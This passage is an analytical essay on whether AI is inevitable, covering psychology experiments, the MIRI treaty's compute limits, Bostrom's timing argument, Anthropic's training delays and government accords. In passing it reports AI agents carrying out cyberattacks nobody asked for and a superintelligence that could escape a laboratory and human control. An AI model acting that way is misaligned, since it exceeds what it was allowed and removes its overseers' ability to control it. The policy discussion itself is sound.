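Jedlička thinks that whether people resist AI depends partly on how they interpret it, so calling it inevitable could matter. But no one seems to have published an experiment comparing support for regulation between people told that AI is inevitable and people told that it is not. The closest evidence comes from research on how people react to other things they expect to happen.

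*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) found that when people cared about an outcome, they rated it as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if they would normally dislike it. Before the 2000 American presidential election, the researchers varied how likely each candidate's victory seemed to 288 people and asked how desirable it would be. They also asked 203 students to rate a rise or a cut in tuition fees, described as having a low, medium or high chance of happening. People who are worried about superintelligence might similarly come to think better of it if they heard it was probably coming.

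In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect; others read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain liked the lower limits more (a standardised coefficient of 0.26, where zero means no effect), and those told it was only likely liked them less (−0.18, just short of statistical significance). The effects were larger among frequent drivers, who had more to lose, at 0.41 and −0.40.

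The second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought the ban was certain said they cared less about using their phones in the car, while those who thought it was "very likely" or "somewhat likely" said they cared more. Neither change occurred when the ban was in India.

If these results apply to AI, people might accept it when told it is inevitable but fight it when told it is only very likely. But the samples were small, and the results don't fully agree with Kay and colleagues' finding that people came to view outcomes more favorably while those outcomes were still uncertain. This may be because a new president doesn't restrict people's freedom as obviously as a driving ban does. Both studies also measured opinions, and people can resent a technology without doing anything about it.

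Laurin later looked for the same tendency outside the laboratory, in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles on city property in 2014. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that she surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 the following week. Attitudes to the ban were more favourable in the second survey, although at least 21 of the people in it had not answered the first. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* describes an experiment in which 719 people imagined a 30 per cent tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. They were angrier when they imagined the government had yet to introduce it than when they imagined it was already in force.

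If people get used to whatever seems settled, they would probably also get used to a ban on superintelligence once it was law, so this tendency does not favour AI companies in particular.

Experiments have also tested messages about AI itself. In one, 2,440 American adults read about AI's rapid development, and some read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, they expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation. So messages about AI can influence what people want from governments, but saying that AI is coming soon may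 not be enough.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people talk about social issues, tested a message almost opposite to the claim that AI is inevitable. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys with a total of 7,867 American adults. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people were less inclined to think AI could function without humans after reading how humans design it, choose its data and interpret its results. In focus groups and interviews, people who had feared that AI would take over became calmer when they read that it was not conscious, and began to describe it as something humans could control.

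The FrameWorks Institute regards this as a success because it considers the fear of a takeover a misconception. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, because the danger they describe does not require a conscious machine. A message that convinces people they can control AI may also lead them to think that controlling it is unnecessary.

All these experiments tested students or the general public, but a small number of executives, investors and officials make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. Altman's email is probably better evidence than any of the surveys of how belief in inevitability affects such people.

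### Warnings that may have sped AI up

*Prophets of Inevitability* says that people who predict an inevitable future collect lecture fees and book contracts, and Fast Company Middle East advises readers to pay attention to who calls AI inevitable, and why. This is sensible advice, but people who profit from a prediction may still be right, so their motive is only a reason to look for independent evidence.

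Pessimists may have helped to bring about AI too. Zachary, in Technology and Society, compares warnings about AI to the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Zachary thinks the letter shows how a warning can set off a race to build the thing people fear, because they assume that the only defence is to get it first.

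The letter was less decisive than this suggests. The committee Roosevelt set up in response initially received only $6,000 for experiments, and the project grew large only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The letter also asked for faster research, so it was a proposal as well as a warning.

The physicist Leo Szilard had read about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, and Wells's warning made him cautious. When he worked out in the 1930s how a chain reaction might produce such a bomb, he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But a few years later, his fear that Germany would build a bomb gave him a reason to hurry, and he urged the Americans to investigate.

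Something similar seems to have happened with AI. DeepMind's founders met one of their first major investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had organised. Musk and Altman both warned publicly about superintelligence before they started OpenAI, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, partly over safety concerns. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

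Altman probably exaggerated when he gave one of his fiercest critics the credit. The neural network that transformed the field in 2012 came from university researchers trying to make computers recognise pictures, and it owed little to warnings about superintelligence. The warnings probably brought money and talented people into AI sooner, but nobody has measured how much time this saved.

Pessimists who call AI both deadly and unstoppable risk encouraging more people to build it. Ambitious people who hear that a machine could overpower everyone also learn how powerful it would be. Their fear gives them a reason to support a ban if they think governments can stop it, but if they think nobody can, they may decide, as Altman did in 2015, that they had better build it themselves.

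## What kinds of restraint does each view support?

What someone can sensibly propose depends on which parts of the future they think people can still change. Altman believed nobody could stop AI, and he responded by building it. Others who share his belief try to make AI safer or prepare society for it.

| Proposal | What people must be able to change | What people need not be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
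| Ban or long pause | Whether and when anyone builds superintelligence | Make it safe with present methods |
| Differential technological development | The order in which technologies arrive | Stop any technology for good |
| Safety work and adaptation | How companies build the machines and how people use them | Delay the machines |
| Acceleration | The date when the machines arrive | Make them safer by waiting |

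### Bans and long pauses

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opened for signature in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. The statement had more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and right.

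A breakthrough in safety would meet the first condition but not the second, so the public could still refuse a safe superintelligence, for example because it would eliminate jobs. People can also sign without believing that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how, which probably helped so many people agree on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book has an online companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, that deals with enforcement. Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could monitor it and order a halt. Smaller runs would need no permission. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every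 cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities the agency could inspect.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, proposes the same limits. These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally repeat the training run for R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The paper estimates that this run used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

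The MIRI researchers would also restrict some research, because better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that a company could train it without telling anyone.

All this assumes that states can coordinate. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that competition is powerful. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two to lead a coalition that nearly every country would join. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

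Someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable can support such a halt if they mean only that it will arrive eventually. The MIRI researchers expect the halt to last perhaps decades, not forever, and they think even five years might reduce the danger substantially. The proposal makes much less sense to someone who expects the coalition to collapse within months.

### Changing the order of inventions

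In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) doubted that governments could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could affect how quickly each technology developed, and possibly which came first. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

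Suppose engineered viruses will be easy to make in ten years, and a vaccine against all of them will take twelve. People would be defenceless for two years. If governments spent enough to get the vaccine three years sooner, they would close that gap without stopping anyone from learning to make a virus.

The proposal therefore survives the objection that every feasible technology will eventually arrive. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, discusses this objection and quotes Bostrom's 2019 version of the principle, which also favours technologies that protect humanity from natural dangers. Bostrom's completion conjecture is about which capabilities people will eventually have, so it doesn't settle the order in which they will develop them.

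Bostrom did not think changing the order would be enough. He also wanted countries to rely less on their own military strength and to build an international security system that could prevent arms races. His doubts about bans applied mainly to technologies that people can make without rare materials or large factories. The most advanced AI currently depends on chips from very few factories, so those doubts may not apply to it.

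Drago's main example of differential development is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with coal. He argues that the worse a technology's side effects are, the more money there is in inventing a substitute. He also cites the space race, in which the American government paid for a journey that no ordinary market would have funded and became an early customer for integrated circuits.

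The energy example is good evidence that people can change which technologies are competitive, but it also suggests that the harm may be slow to fall. Renewables produce about a third of the world's electricity. Drago says close to half, which is nearer to their share of generating capacity. The world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024. A slow and partial replacement would do little to protect people from a machine that could do irreversible damage the first time somebody switched it on.

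Drago sees time as a problem, because he expects AI to leave less of it for developing alternatives than engineers had between industrialisation and dangerous climate change. He wants developers to build AI that helps workers do their jobs before others build AI that replaces those workers. He thinks they should start now, because ordinary people still have wages to spend on AI that helps them.

The principle is hard to apply when one discovery has both good and bad effects. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer to use, but also easier to sell, and the company can spend the profits on a more powerful model. The MIRI researchers add that even if defenders would win in the long run, attackers may get powerful AI before the defenders have secured their systems.

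### Influencing what arrives

People who think they can't delay the machines may still hope to influence what kind arrives, as Vinge did when he wrote of setting initial conditions. Joy (2006) moved some way towards this view in *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, telling a TED audience, "We can't pick the future, but we can steer the future."

By then Joy was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which had just raised $200 million to invest in defences against pandemics. He said this work might not stop a flu pandemic but would make one less likely to get past our defences. He also wanted companies that do dangerous work to buy insurance against catastrophe. A company with a new drug, for example, would have to convince an actuary, rather than a regulator, that the drug was safe.

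Insurance can make companies more careful about accidents that an insurer could pay for. It is less suited to the disaster Joy feared in 2000, because nobody could pay compensation for human extinction, and actuaries would have no past cases to base a premium on.

In his TED talk, Bill Joy still said that more technology could not solve the problem and that society had to limit access to certain information, much as he had argued when he proposed relinquishment. But he now talked about improving the odds, and he was investing in technology to do it. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, thought Joy had changed from a pessimist into "something of a cautiously optimistic agnostic", though the change was smaller than this suggests.

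Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can reduce the risk from AI. He says the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Of the four claims, he denies that the effects are built in.

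Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are possible and then relies on market forces to spread them. When someone joins the company because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

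Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while also competing on safety, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify this. The strategy reduces the danger only if rivals copy Anthropic's caution more than its speed, and a story about recruits is weak evidence that they do.

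Adaptation extends the same approach to everyone outside the companies. Hospitals can limit what an AI may do without a doctor, and governments can strengthen power grids and retrain workers. None of this needs a treaty, so it appeals to people who doubt that states will cooperate. The MIRI researchers support such work but think it would fail against superintelligence, which they expect to make possible at least one new catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against.

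### If waiting only costs lives

The case for acceleration is strongest if waiting would not make AI safer, because delay would then only lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026) gives a careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Doing nothing is also dangerous, because people keep dying of disease and old age.

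He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

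This first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Most supporters of a ban want to wait until it is safer, so the comparison does little to resolve their disagreement with Bostrom. When he assumes that the risk falls over time, he finds that the best delay is often a few years. The best delay is shortest when the risk is already low or when waiting hardly reduces it. However, he recommends never launching if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes no progress.

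For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that people would still be in control during the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares would say the pause would come too late, because they think a superintelligence could escape from the laboratory. Bostrom also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

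Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who fears an AI catastrophe, reads Bostrom's new paper as an argument for acceleration. The paper is compatible with *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom accepted a delay of millions of years for a small reduction in risk, because he was then counting everyone who might ever live and now counts only people alive today. He leaves the wider question for later work.

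### Anthropic slows down

Amodei's opinion has changed more clearly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favored slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

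This is Collingridge's problem again. Researchers can learn more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023, but the industry they have to slow now has far more money and momentum.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. A treaty that bound China could address the first reason but not the other two, so he and supporters of a ban disagree about more than whether anyone can stop AI.

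Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary.

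Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It calls this an experiment, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the wait could grow longer. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days.

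The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI sped up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

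A six-week delay probably has such a small effect because Anthropic's research will continue in the meantime. When training starts in January, the engineers can use whatever they have learned since November. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it slows the research itself with each new model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He and the forecasters can both be right, because six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still have little effect on when the world gets dangerous AI.

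We therefore can't infer much from the small estimate about what companies could achieve by slowing down together. Suppose that three companies would reach a dangerous capability in 24, 26 and 27 months. If only the first stopped work for six months, the second would reach the capability in month 26, so the world would gain only two months. If all three stopped for six months, the world would gain all six. A company that stops alone can delay the capability only until its closest rival reaches it, however long it stops.

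Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei, by contrast, seems to think a slowdown within the United States might be enough.

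Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer almost worthless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he writes that the company is proposing to slow to 85 when it needs to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous level, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks.

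In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision when it organised a statement that November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories range from safety researchers to accelerationists, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

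Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks later. The delay is modest evidence against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice, since a company in a close race gave up some time soon after selling shares to the public. But a voluntary delay is a weaker basis for cooperation than a promise, because rivals are less likely to slow down in return if they think Anthropic may change its mind in January.

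### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

Governments have so far asked companies to be careful but not to stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

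The accord assumes that companies can keep control of their systems if they are careful enough and outsiders check their work, and that they will do this without the threat of a legal penalty. By signing together, the six companies reduce the risk that one will lose business by being careful, but each still has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. All six are American, so the accord does nothing about the fear that China will develop the technology first.

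In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that countries should agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

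Burnham therefore treats human control as something people could lose and governments can decide to keep. How much restraint keeping it would require depends on what "control" means. If it only means an off switch for every system, companies could sign up to the Compact and continue much as before. But if governments had to be confident that they could control a superintelligence before allowing anyone to build it, the Compact would amount to a ban for now, assuming Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to control one.

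### What restraint would cost

The MIRI researchers acknowledge drawbacks to their proposal. People could keep using today's AI and developing specialised tools such as self-driving cars, but they would have to wait longer for any cure that only a more capable AI could find. The United States would give up its lead, investors would lose money, and inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

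Enforcement would require governments to keep track of the people who have the skills to do the restricted research, using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The researchers think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of such people. The surveillance would seriously intrude on them but leave most others alone.

If research continued, home computers might eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous models. The MIRI researchers doubt that governments could monitor every home computer, and think it would be wrong to try. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using devastating technologies that were easy to make. While training still takes a large data centre, a ban on superintelligence would need much less surveillance, so anyone who values privacy has a reason to prefer an early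 ban to a late one.

A ban would also give a few officials a lot of power. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, the head of the new agency could immediately change the limits on training in an emergency, though a change would lapse after thirty days unless a 15-member council approved it. Countries that stayed out would lose access to large clusters of AI chips. If sanctions did not stop a forbidden project, the MIRI researchers would let governments take stronger measures to disrupt it, which could start a war if the project belonged to a nuclear power.

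The researchers reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because if a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, between one and ten people might be in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This answer is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is a long way off, governments could abuse their new powers for decades before anyone was able to build the machine those powers were meant to protect people from.
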